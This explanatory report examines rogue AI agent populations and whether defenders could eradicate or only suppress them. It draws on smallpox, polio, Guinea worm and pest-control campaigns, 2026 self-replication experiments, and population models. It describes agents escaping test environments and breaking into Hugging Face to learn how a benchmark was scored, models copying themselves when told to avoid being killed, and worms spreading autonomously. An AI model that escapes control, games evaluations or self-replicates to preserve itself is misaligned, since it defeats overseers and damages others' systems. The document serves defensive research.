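# Eradicating rogue AI or suppressing it to a tolerable level

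## Rogue AI populations and the possible goals of a campaign against them

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that runs outside the control of any person or organisation responsible for it. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, move files and carry on for many steps without anyone's approval. A rogue population is all such agents running at a given time, provided that together they can add new ones. If such a population established itself, the people fighting it could attempt eradication, which means permanently reducing the number of rogue agents worldwide to zero, after which the effort can stop. Or they could settle for suppression, which means holding the number down with measures that never end.

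As of December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a self-sustaining population of rogue AIs. The argument over whether to eradicate or suppress them therefore rests on laboratory experiments, mathematical models of population growth and decline, and the results of past efforts to eliminate other things that spread or regroup, such as smallpox and computer worms (malicious programs that copy themselves between machines).

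A working copy of an agent has three parts: the model's weights, which are the large file of numbers that training produces; the software that runs those weights on a processor; and the harness, a surrounding program that gives the model its tools and instructions. A person or program that puts all three on a suitable machine has a second agent as capable as the first.

An agent is rogue if no one controls it, regardless of motive or origin. An agent that slipped out of a company's test counts, and so does one that a criminal released on purpose and can no longer steer. An agent that still obeys its criminal owner does not count, because the police can look for the owner. A rogue population must also be able to add new members, since a handful of stray agents that cannot copy themselves will dwindle as the owners of the machines they run on notice them and wipe the machines. A population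 sustains itself only if additions keep pace with removals without human help.

### Break-outs and full escape

The phrase "rogue AI" had a broad meaning in 2026. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of event. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody else's system, which human criminals and ordinary malware do every day. Breaking out is leaving an environment that the operators built to confine the agent. Both had already happened when Sourbut wrote in October. The other two, full escape and the infiltration of an organisation from inside, were still hypothetical, though Sourbut thought they were perhaps not far off.

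For a campaign of eradication or suppression, the important distinction is between breaking out and full escape. An agent can break out of a test and act on the internet while its weights stay on the developer's own computers, in which case the developer can end the episode by stopping the run. After a full escape, the developer can no longer do this, because the model is running on hardware that the developer does not own and may not be able to find. One escaped agent on one machine is still far from a population. To become one, it has to find more machines and set up copies on them faster than it loses copies.

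### Replication experiments

Several teams have tested parts of that sequence in closed settings. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and its partners, did the fullest test of spread, reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). They built a worm that carries an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. They released it 15 times, for seven days each without human help, on an isolated network of 33 hosts (Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices). On average the worm gained elevated access to 23.1 hosts and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies reached seven generations, and the average chain reached about five.

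Starting from one machine, that is a little over four doublings in a week. This is an average over a small network that the worm partly filled, so it should not be projected onto the internet. Two other results matter more for the long run. First, the worm supplied its own computing power. It set up another copy of the model on each machine it took that had a capable graphics processor, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those machines, so no outside company could cut off access to the model. Second, during the runs the worm used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public only after the model's training had ended. Defenders could stop earlier worms by patching the fixed set of vulnerabilities they exploited, but that would not be enough against a worm that can develop new attacks from new advisories.

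Guan and colleagues put common vulnerabilities on every host, so the network was more uniformly open to attack than a well-maintained one would be. They did not test whether the worm could survive people trying to remove it. In another respect, the experiment probably understates the danger, because the researchers deliberately left out any means of concealment and built in features to contain the spread. It is unclear whether the experiment overstates or understates the danger overall.

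In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, measured how often a single attempt at copying succeeds. In each of over 1,000 runs, it gave an agent one target machine and counted a success when a new copy of a model on that machine answered requests. Among open-weight models from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, the highest success rate was 33%, from a model small enough to run on one datacentre processor. A larger Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs.

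Success rates rose sharply across model generations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) in 16%, and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never succeeded, but GPT-5.4 did in 33% of runs. These percentages exclude runs where the model refused the task. Refusals were common for some models (GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs) and rare for others. Both companies have since built stronger systems.

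Copies could also make further copies. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave a single instruction to an agent on a machine in Canada. The agent copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers ended the test while the last copy was still working. In repeated laboratory trials, success rates were only 9% for the second step and 6% for the third.

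Even with a success rate as low as one in sixteen, an agent can leave descendants if nothing interrupts its failed attempts, and nothing in this experiment did. Each target had a single easy flaw and no layers of defence, and each machine could already reach the next target under a known name. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own, so their scores measure skill at replicating a model but do not show that either company's model could copy itself out of the company's systems. The researchers had also told every agent to replicate.

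The evidence that an agent would begin copying itself without such an order is weaker. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai and colleagues tested 32 models and found that 11 copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Such a prompt is close to an instruction. But a rogue population could arise even if no model were inclined to replicate on its own, because it would be enough for one person to order an agent to copy itself and then give up control of it.

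Anthropic's work of autumn 2026 examined where such agents could run. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at cheap connected devices such as off-brand television boxes and smart ovens. Most earlier discussion had assumed that a capable model needs datacentre hardware, which is expensive and has owners who watch their bills. A model with 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, got a language model running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many individual replication steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a much larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, as did stronger models.

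Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level on this task by the end of 2026, based on the past rate of improvement. They expect replicators that carry their own weights on such devices to be possible soon afterwards. They think the spread might be slow, with a doubling time of days. It would also be hard to stop, because a population scattered over household devices has no central point to shut off.

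That forecast drew objections. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that the tests were simplified and omitted some security steps. Critics whose views appear in The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) go further and argue that Anthropic did not show self-replication on the devices, because the model in charge was running elsewhere during the experiments. This is a fair point about television boxes, but it does not apply to the Toronto and Palisade results, where the copied model ran on a machine that the agent had just taken over, at least when that machine had a good graphics processor. It is still unclear how soon the hardware requirement will fall, and a forecast from past trends is weaker evidence on that than a working demonstration would be.

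### The July 2026 incident and the present state of the threat

The best-known real event happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking skill, with some safeguards loosened. Agents left the supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Hugging Face reported many thousands of individual actions. Early accounts, including one in Scientific American, said the agents aimed to steal the benchmark's hidden answers. In August METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. One expert objected to the word "rogue", arguing that the agent did what its operators had asked and cheated along the way. The definition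 used here does not depend on motive. The agents escaped their operators' control for a time, but they never made a full escape under Sourbut's classification, and they did not establish a population.

Other incidents from the year look similar. According to Scientific American, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions on the open internet during a cybersecurity exercise. In *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories*, from the end of November, Miner (2026) sorted the year's headlines about escaped AI into three infrastructure failures and one controlled study, none of which was a self-sustaining population.

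One reason to expect that no rogue AI population exists yet is economic. The strongest downloadable models need expensive hardware, and an agent that has to rent or steal it competes with every paying customer. If small models become good enough to replicate on cheap devices, that obstacle shrinks.

The absence of reports also does not establish that no rogue population exists, because even a developer with good reason to search its own logs thoroughly can miss an incident. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and disclosed three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling material for METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts.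 An agent on a stranger's machine would be harder to detect, because nobody would have its transcripts. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues more generally that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the models can do. A small population could exist without public knowledge, though nothing at present suggests that one does.

### Four goals from public health

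Epidemiologists have argued for decades over what it means to get rid of something that spreads, and their terms apply fairly well to software. In 1997 a Dahlem Workshop in Berlin defined a series of increasingly ambitious goals for campaigns against infectious disease, and Walter Dowdle published the definitions the following year.

| Goal | Meaning in public health | Disease example | Equivalent for rogue AI |
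|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases or harm at a locally acceptable level; measures must continue | Diarrhoeal diseases | A low number of agents that security teams keep removing, much as email providers hold down spam |
| Elimination | Zero cases in a defined area; measures must continue | Poliomyelitis | A cloud company with no rogue agents on its machines, which goes on screening because agents still run elsewhere |
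| Eradication | Permanent worldwide zero; measures can stop | Smallpox | No rogue agent running anywhere, and the teams that hunted them disbanded |
| Extinction | The agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory | None | No copy of the model left, including backups and disconnected drives |

Suppression corresponds to control in the Dahlem definitions, which allow a control campaign to reduce illness and death without reducing the number of infections. Defenders of computer networks could similarly harden the systems that matter most and leave some agents running where they do little damage. Somebody would still have to decide what level is acceptable, and the number of agents is a poor guide to that, since one capable agent on good hardware might do more harm than a thousand on television boxes.

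Elimination depends on having an area with a border. A country can vaccinate its residents and watch its ports. The nearest equivalent in software is a network under a single administrator, such as a company or a cloud provider, but that network is constantly connected to the rest of the world. The workshop also recognised a weaker form of elimination, in which the disease disappears but its cause remains. In the standard example, neonatal tetanus, clean deliveries and vaccination can bring the number of sick infants in a region to zero while the bacterium stays in the soil. Rogue AI is in much the same position because open-weight models remain available for anyone to download and start again.

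Eradication is attractive because it ends the expense of control. Countries stopped vaccinating against smallpox once it was gone. Eradicating rogue AI would save less, because much of the spending on computer security would continue whether or not rogue agents existed. The savings would come mainly from no longer hunting the agents or running any special checks on who rents computing power. The definition of eradication also refers to one specific agent, so eradicating smallpox did nothing about measles. A campaign might likewise remove every descendant of one escaped model and still face the escape of a different model a month later. "Eradicating rogue AI" can therefore mean removing one lineage or permanently keeping the number of all rogue AIs at zero, which is far more demanding.

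Smallpox also illustrates the difference between eradication and extinction. The virus no longer infects anyone, but two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, still hold samples. Extinction is at least conceivable for a closed model that never leaked, because the developer can delete its own files. But once thousands of strangers have downloaded a model, nobody could delete every copy or confirm that none remained.

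### Two views of a remnant

One position is that if a campaign reduced a rogue population to a small remnant, the remnant would be an ordinary nuisance, which security teams could manage indefinitely alongside the viruses, worms and frauds they already deal with. Its supporters can cite Sourbut's judgement that conventional cyberattacks are largely manageable, though they cost trillions of dollars a year, and Bonifacic's (2026) conclusion, in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, that the threat is less novel than it seems.

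The opposing position is that a remnant can still grow and adapt, so a low number this year doesn't guarantee a low number next year. This argument doesn't depend on whether the agents would evolve in the biological sense, which is disputed. Perrigo (2026) makes the natural comparison in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*. The best experimental support so far is the Toronto worm, which used vulnerabilities that became public after its model was trained.

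## The conditions eradication requires, and whether rogue AI meets them

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have eradicated. The campaigns against polio and guinea worm, the two diseases closest to eradication, are both more than 25 years past their first deadlines. Researchers in public health and pest control have drawn on campaigns like these to make checklists of what eradication requires, which can help judge whether eradicating rogue AI is a realistic goal.

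### Smallpox

When the World Health Organization (WHO) began its intensified campaign in 1967, smallpox was infecting an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. Ten years later it had stopped spreading, and the biology of the virus was a major reason.

Smallpox infected only humans, so once it stopped spreading between people, no animal could bring it back, and only laboratory stocks remained. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, so health workers could find outbreaks by showing villagers a photograph, and people were infectious mainly after they had become visibly ill. Survivors were usually immune for life, so each infection left one fewer person who could catch the virus. The vaccine gave years of protection from a single dose, cost little, and in freeze-dried form lasted about a month in tropical heat.

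The smallpox campaign's original plan was mass vaccination. In December 1966 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, did not have enough vaccine for that, so his team looked for each case and vaccinated the people around it. This approach, known as ring vaccination, could work because symptoms took about 12 days to appear after infection, and a dose within three or four days of exposure usually prevented the disease. A team that moved quickly could therefore stop an outbreak from spreading without vaccinating the whole country.

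The last person to catch the more lethal form of smallpox naturally was Rahima Banu, a two-year-old in Bangladesh, in October 1975. The last to catch any form naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. A laboratory outbreak in Birmingham, England, killed one person in 1978. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. The intensified campaign had cost about $300 million.

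### Polio

Polio seemed a good next candidate because it also has no animal host and a cheap oral vaccine protects against it. In 1988, when polio was paralysing about 350,000 people a year, the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate it by 2000. Cases of wild polio have since fallen by 99.9%, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026), but have never reached zero. SZU's *Polio Global update 12Aug2026* (2026), a WHO table republished by the Czech public health institute, lists 176 cases in 2019, 6 in 2021, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025.

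The number has risen again in 2026. Afghanistan had 50 cases by early November, compared with 21 in all of 2025 (Herriman, *Polio*, 2026). Pakistan announced its twelfth case on 4 December (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026*, 2026). The two countries have had at least 62 cases between them, more than the worldwide total for 2025.

The main difference from smallpox is that most polio infections cause no symptoms, and only about one in 200 causes paralysis. By the time doctors see a paralysed child, the virus may have passed through hundreds of people, so there is no obvious ring of contacts to vaccinate. Health workers instead have to vaccinate nearly every young child, repeatedly, and test sewage for the virus. Pakistan's December campaign alone aims to reach more than 45 million children.

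The oral vaccine can also cause polio. It contains a live, weakened virus that multiplies in a child's gut and can spread to other people. Where few children are immune, the virus can circulate long enough to regain the ability to paralyse. Health agencies classify it as "circulating" once they find genetically linked samples from at least two sources, two or more months apart, according to HumanitarianWeb's *Circulating vaccine-derived poliovirus type 1- Israel*. SZU's *Polio Global update 29Jull2026* (2026) lists 448 cases of paralysis from type 2 vaccine-derived virus in 2024 and 227 in 2025, more than four times the number from wild polio in each year.

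Vaccinators also cannot reach some children. Pakistani officials say that insecurity has left children unvaccinated in Bannu, a north-western district with four of the country's 12 cases. KabulNow (2026) reports that WHO has urged the Taliban authorities in Afghanistan to explore house-to-house vaccination. These are the last two countries where wild polio is endemic, and the virus spreads between them in both directions. Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026) reports that Afghan officials blame this year's rise on the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Herriman reports that three recent Pakistani cases were genetically linked to Afghanistan.

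The campaign missed its 2000 deadline and then missed later dates for stopping transmission, including the ends of 2012, 2014 and 2023. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), published in May, gives the current target as 2026. After December's case in Pakistan, the campaign will almost certainly miss that target too.

### Guinea worm

People catch Guinea worm, a parasite, by drinking water that contains tiny crustaceans carrying its larvae. About a year later, a worm up to a metre long emerges through a painful blister, often on the leg. When the person cools the wound in a pond, the worm releases new larvae and the cycle begins again. No vaccine or drug exists. The campaign has relied on cloth filters, treating ponds, and persuading people with emerging worms to stay out of the water.

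These simple measures have cut Guinea worm cases from an estimated 3.5 million a year in 1986 to only 10 in 2025, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). But the first target date for eradication was 1995, and the current one is 2030. Dogs account for much of the recent delay. In 2012 health workers in Chad began finding many dogs infected with the same species of worm that infects people. Water filters don't protect dogs, and a worm emerging from a dog can contaminate a pond just as one from a person can.

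The Carter Center's provisional figures for 2025 add up to 683 infected animals, 445 of them in Cameroon. Human cases fell by a third that year while animal infections rose slightly, so counting only human cases would have made the campaign seem closer to finishing than it was. Progress against animal infections can also reverse. In the Chadian province of Moyen-Chari, infections fell from 873 in 2019 to 26 in 2025, then rose to 32 in 2026, according to Alwihda Info's *Tchad : ver de Guinée au Moyen-Chari* (2026). Local officials are asking owners to keep their dogs at home and say too few infected animals are being isolated.

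### Two checklists for eradication

The 1997 Dahlem Workshop, besides defining the possible goals of a campaign, considered which diseases people could eradicate. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, gives its three main indicators:

- An effective intervention can interrupt transmission.
- Practical tests can detect any level of infection that could lead to transmission.
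- The agent needs humans for its life cycle, has no other vertebrate reservoir and does not multiply in the environment.

Smallpox met all three conditions. Guinea worm does not meet the reservoir condition, although Dowdle notes that a reservoir is not an absolute barrier if people have effective tools to use against it. Polio comes close to meeting all three, but the campaign to eradicate it is still unfinished. The workshop added economic, social and political conditions to the biological ones, including commitment that lasts to the end. Dowdle warns that eradication programmes are especially vulnerable to war and civil disturbance, which are common in the last places where polio spreads.

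Rogue AI does poorly on the Dahlem indicators. Defenders can wipe an infected machine and patch the flaw that let the agent in. But a patch protects less than the smallpox vaccine did, because it leaves other flaws open, including newly published ones like those the Toronto worm exploited. No general test can reliably find an agent that is trying to hide. Stored model files are also a reservoir, since anyone who has one can start a new agent from it.

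Pest control is in some ways a closer comparison, because animals move around and learn to avoid the people hunting them. The standard checklist dates from 1995. Bomford and O'Brien, in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*, list three conditions without which eradication will fail:

- Removal is faster than population growth at every density.
- No new animals arrive.
- Every animal that can breed is at risk of removal.

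Three more conditions determine whether eradication is a better choice than continuing control. Hunters must be able to detect animals at low density, the benefits must justify the costs, and the social and political setting must be favourable.

This condition is hard to meet because it must hold "at every density". Bomford and O'Brien quote another researcher's warning that, if the aim is eradication, "an operation that kills 99% of the population is a failure". On Raoul Island in New Zealand, eradicating feral goats took 12 years. The survivors of each cull learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and as the vegetation recovered, better-fed goats doubled their birth rate. Finding the last goat took 1,000 hunter-days on an island of less than 30 square kilometres.

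### The pest criteria applied to rogue AI

Bomford and O'Brien applied their criteria to feral goats across mainland Australia and concluded that eradication was neither feasible nor desirable. The case is a useful comparison because the goats share some of the features that would make rogue AI hard to eradicate. The verdicts on rogue AI below are judgements from limited evidence, since nobody has yet had to fight a population of rogue AIs.

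| Criterion | Feral goats, according to Bomford and O'Brien | Rogue AI | Main reason for the AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal outpaces growth at every density | Probably not | Unknown | Nobody has measured growth against active defenders |
| No new arrivals | No | Unmet | Anyone can release an agent built on an open-weight model |
| Every breeding individual at risk | Probably yes | Unmet at present | Some machines are beyond defenders' legal or technical reach |
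| Detection at low density | Probably not | Unmet at present | A quiet agent can resemble ordinary software |
| Favourable costs | Probably not | Unknown | Neither the damage nor the cost of a campaign is known |
| Political support | Uncertain | Unknown | It would need cooperation from nearly every country |

**Removal and growth.** The Toronto worm spread from one machine to an average of 20.4 in a week. At that rate, defenders would have to clear about a third of the infected machines every day to stop the number from growing. If the number doubled every five days, which is nearer to what Zhou and Freeman expect on household devices, defenders would have to clear about 13% a day. By comparison, feral goats under culling increase by about 75% a year. But nobody was defending the Toronto network, so growth on the real internet could be much slower.

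It is also unclear whether the last agents would be as expensive to find as the last goats. A hunter's costs rise as animals become scarce, but an automated scan costs the same whether it finds a million agents or one. In 2013 researchers at the University of Michigan released ZMap, which can probe nearly every public address in IPv4, the older but still common internet addressing system, in under an hour. But such scans find only machines that respond to probes from the open internet, and most household devices are behind routers that block those probes.

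Defenders' success also depends on whether they patch a machine after removing an agent from it. If they don't, another agent can take it over, much as goats that survive a cull breed faster because they have more to eat. Patching reduces the number of machines that agents can take over, at least until someone finds another flaw.

Eradication requires stopping new arrivals, and rogue AI most clearly fails this condition. Bomford and O'Brien concluded that clearing feral goats from Australia would require banning domestic goats from the country's pastoral zone, because escaped animals would keep founding new herds. They thought that eradicating feral cats was probably impossible wherever people keep cats as pets. Open-weight models present the same difficulty, because millions of people use them legitimately and any user could release an agent, deliberately or by accident. Stopping new arrivals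 would mean restricting the models themselves, including copies people already have.

Pest controllers in California have had to eradicate the same insect repeatedly because it keeps being introduced. Of their 27 "successful" insect eradications, 15 were of the oriental fruit fly. A campaign against rogue AI could likewise eliminate every rogue AI many times and still have to continue if new ones kept appearing.

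**Every breeding individual must be at risk.** Defenders can combine methods, since no single one has to work on every agent. On New Zealand's Kapiti Island, hunters removed all the possums by using traps, poison and trained dogs, so that an animal that avoided one method was still vulnerable to another. Against rogue AI, cloud companies could close accounts, internet providers could disconnect infected customers, and manufacturers could send out updates. An agent running on a private server in a country that refuses to cooperate might escape all of these.

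Programs that spread by themselves and remove the agents could reach more machines. Someone tried this approach against another worm in August 2003 by releasing Welchia, a worm that deleted Blaster from Windows computers and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted networks. The risk would be greater with capable AI agents, since a self-copying program built to remove them could also escape control. The oral polio vaccine carries a similar risk, because its weakened virus can spread between people and, in rare cases, regain the ability to cause polio.

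Eradication requires detecting the population at low density. Bomford and O'Brien call for a measure that is sensitive near zero and reaches zero when the population does, though it need not give an exact count. Nobody has such a measure for rogue AI. Even Anthropic's first search of its own test records missed an incident. As with polio, the absence of visible harm would be weak evidence that transmission had stopped.

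Goat hunters sometimes find the last animals by fitting a goat with a radio collar, releasing it and following it to the remaining herd. Defenders might similarly capture a rogue agent and watch which other machines it contacts. But the method does not work on feral pigs, which are less sociable, and it would not work on agents that never communicate with one another.

**Costs and political support.** Whether eradication would be worthwhile depends on how much damage a remnant would do, which nobody knows. The hardest political problem might be getting access to other people's property. Bomford and O'Brien say that pest controllers need legal authority to enter private land, and defenders would need similar authority to access private computers. In 2021 a court allowed the FBI to remove malicious code from hundreds of American computers without first asking their owners. But that order applied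 in only one country, and endemic transmission in just a few countries has kept polio from being eradicated for decades.

### Advantages for defenders

Rogue AI may be easier to remove than some comparisons with living things suggest. A goat can live on almost any vegetation, while an agent needs a processor with enough memory, a power supply and usually a network connection. The cost of suitable hardware is probably the defenders' most dependable advantage today, but that advantage will weaken if Zhou and Freeman are right about cheap devices.

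Defenders can also patch computers far faster than any health service can vaccinate a population. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, even though the company withdrew it after 78 minutes. A useful patch can spread just as quickly, and a major software company can reach most of its customers within days. The machines that miss out tend to be old or cheap devices whose makers no longer issue updates and whose owners are least likely to notice an intruder.

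Agents can spread far faster than smallpox. Foege's team had days to reach the contacts of each case, but in Palisade's demonstration each new copy took less than an hour on average, so a digital version of ring vaccination would have to be largely automatic. Bomford and O'Brien cite evidence that how far animals travel matters more to eradication than how fast they breed. British campaigns succeeded against muskrats and coypus, which breed quickly but spread slowly, and failed against mink, which breed more slowly but travel further. For a rogue agent, the ring might include any machine it could reach over the internet.

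Copies of a model are identical, which gives defenders an advantage with no real equivalent in pest control. If they recover one copy, they can test it as often as they like to find an input that makes it stop or reveal itself. Any weakness they find may be present in every other copy, so they could use it against all the agents at once, before any had time to adapt. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, notes that a single aerial baiting can be enough to remove rodents, whereas larger animals often need several rounds of hunting with different methods. The advantage shrinks if agents alter their weights, run on different models or use software that filters what reaches the model.

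These advantages would help most against a single lineage soon after its escape. Bomford and O'Brien say the chances of eradication are highest early on, while a population is still confined to a small area. A Scottish campaign eradicated an isolated population of fewer than 5,000 muskrats, while campaigns in continental Europe, where the animals were widespread, failed. If a closed model escaped to a few dozen machines and its developer could secure the original, defenders might plausibly find and delete every running copy. But if anyone posted the weights publicly before the defenders finished, new copies could keep appearing indefinitely.

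## How a suppressed population dies out, holds steady or grows

If defenders cut a rogue population to a few dozen agents, whether it disappears, persists or recovers depends on how fast the remaining agents add new ones, how fast agents are lost, and how many arrive from outside. Nobody has measured these rates for rogue AI, but arithmetic can still show how they interact and which of them defenders would most need to change.

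### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new agents that each agent adds before someone removes it. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1.

Suppose again that agents on household devices double in number every five days when nobody interferes, in line with Zhou and Freeman's forecast. Each agent then produces about 0.14 new agents a day. If defenders take ten days to find and wipe the average agent, R is about 1.4. If they take five days, R is about 0.7, and if they take about seven, R is 1. Defenders can also lower R by patching machines. The independent researcher Andrew Cadotte reports in *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) that Anthropic's stated aim is to keep unauthorised replication "subcritical", which means keeping R below 1.

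When no agents arrive from outside, the population changes by a factor of R each generation, which is the average time an agent survives. At R = 0.8, a population of 50 falls to 40, then 32, then about 26, and after 18 generations the expected number is below one. With the five-day doubling time above, that would take between three and four months. If defenders took one day longer to remove the average agent, R would be about 0.94, and the same decline would take 62 generations, or about 14 months.

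### Introductions and the endemic level

Introductions are new rogue agents that come from outside the existing rogue population, for example because someone starts one from a stored copy of a model. If I is the number of introductions per generation, the next generation consists of the agents that the present one adds, plus the new arrivals:

next N = R × N + I

The population stops changing when the next N equals the present one. Solving N = R × N + I gives the endemic level, the number at which the population settles:

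N = I / (1 − R)

With ten introductions per generation, the population settles at 50 agents if R is 0.8 and at 200 if R is 0.95.

| R | Endemic level with 10 introductions per generation | Generations for 50 agents to fall below one expected agent with no introductions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 38 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 77 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 390 |

The population rises steeply as R approaches 1 because each introduced agent adds R agents on average, those agents add R² more, and so on. Counting the original, the average total is 1 / (1 − R), which is five agents at R = 0.8 and twenty at R = 0.95. A small decline in the defenders' performance can therefore quadruple the population even if R stays below 1.

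Lowering R cannot bring the endemic level to zero. Even at R = 0, when defenders remove every agent before it copies itself, ten new agents still appear in each generation. An R below 1 leads to extinction only if introductions stop. *Some simple rules for estimating reproduction numbers* (2018) similarly states that the reproduction number alone does not determine whether an infectious disease dies out if infected people keep arriving.

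Defenders can also use the formula to estimate R without counting the whole population. At the endemic level, introduced agents make up a fraction 1 − R of each generation. If investigators traced a representative sample of agents and found that a fifth had been introduced from outside, R would be about 0.8. The estimate would be wrong if the population were still growing or shrinking, or if introduced agents were easier to trace than the others.

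A population can also hold steady with no introductions. If R is above 1 while vulnerable machines are plentiful, the agents spread until they have occupied so many machines that each agent only just replaces itself. In the simplest epidemic model, they end up occupying a share of 1 − 1/R of the vulnerable machines, where R is the value when agents are few. If R is 1.25, that share is a fifth. If defenders removed half of those agents in a single sweep, the number would climb back, because the sweep would not have changed R. To keep the number down, they would have to patch machines or permanently speed up removal.

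### Chance at low numbers

These formulas give averages, which are a poor guide to what happens to a small population. Suppose each agent behaves independently and copying and removal happen at constant rates, with R = 0.8. A population that began with 50 agents has an expected size of 0.9 after 18 generations. There is an 83% chance that no agents are left, and in the other 17% of cases an average of about five survive. Defenders would have to continue for 24 generations to have a 95% chance of reaching zero, and for 31 to have a 99% chance.

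*Modelling the Stochastic Importation Dynamics and Establishment of Novel Pathogenic Strains* (2024) describes the general case for epidemics. Once R is below 1 and nobody brings the disease in, it is certain to die out, but the date depends on chance. A campaign that stops on the average extinction date will often stop too early.

Chance can also help defenders when R is above 1. At R = 1.25, a single agent's lineage still has an 80% chance of dying out, because defenders may remove the agent or its first few copies before the lineage grows large. With ten agents, the chance that all ten lineages die out is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* (2020) uses the same calculation for disease cases. According to the paper, cases arriving from outside greatly reduce the chance of such lucky extinctions, and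 if an animal reservoir keeps supplying cases, lasting extinction is effectively impossible unless a permanent intervention holds R below 1.

When introductions are very rare, there are usually no rogue agents. With one introduction every ten generations and R = 0.8, the average population is half an agent. Under the same assumptions as before, there would be no rogue agents about 82% of the time and small clusters the rest of the time. Defenders who looked during one of the gaps could easily conclude that they had eradicated rogue AI.

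### Cooperation and the critical population size

So far we have assumed that R is the same for five agents as for five hundred. That may be wrong if agents help one another. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a message board to share what they had learned about vulnerabilities. If larger groups are better at breaking into machines, R rises as the population grows.

In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found a similar effect in goldfish, which survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now speak of an Allee effect when individuals do better in larger populations. When the effect is strong, a population below a critical density shrinks and may disappear even in an otherwise favourable environment, as *The spread of non‐native species* explains.

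Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply the idea to AI. They count an agent only if it is running and can help to add others, so a copied weights file does not count until someone or something gets it working. Their model uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | Number of agents in the population |
| τ | Average duration of one attempt to add agents, which serves as the unit of time |
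| q | Probability that one agent's independent attempt succeeds |
| p(N) | Probability that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds |
| κ | Average number of agents added per existing agent taking part in a successful attempt |
| μ | Fraction of existing agents lost during one interval of length τ |

When agents do not cooperate, each one makes its own attempt. In one interval the population adds κqN agents on average and loses μN:

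change in N per interval = N × (κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. If it loses a fifth of its agents per interval (μ = 0.2) and each success adds one agent (κ = 1), more than 20% of attempts must succeed. The population's size, N, doesn't affect this threshold because it multiplies additions and losses equally. In this model R equals κq/μ, so this is the usual condition that R must exceed 1.

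When agents cooperate, all N of them work on one shared attempt. If it succeeds, the population gains κN agents, as it might if one newly discovered flaw let every agent take over another machine:

change in N per interval = N × (κp(N) − μ)

To work out how p(N) changes with N, Crawley and Tanaka treat a break-in as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. More agents can explore more branches and share what they find. But each further level of the tree has several times as many branches as the last, so extra agents bring diminishing returns. If a test has found that a group of N₀ agents succeeds with probability p₀, then

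p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

where β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra agents help. Each doubling of the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−β).

In their worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time. Growth requires 20%, since μ/κ is 0.20, so a population of 16 shrinks, with R at 0.5. The collaboration gain is only 0.035, which means that doubling the group lowers its failure rate from 90% to about 88%. The gains nevertheless accumulate. The success rate is about 16% for 100 agents and reaches 20% at about 463. This is the critical population size, and the general formula for it is

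critical size = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

Populations below 463 agents shrink and those above it grow, even though the individual agents are equally capable. A laboratory that tested only 16 agents would wrongly conclude that the model could never sustain a population.

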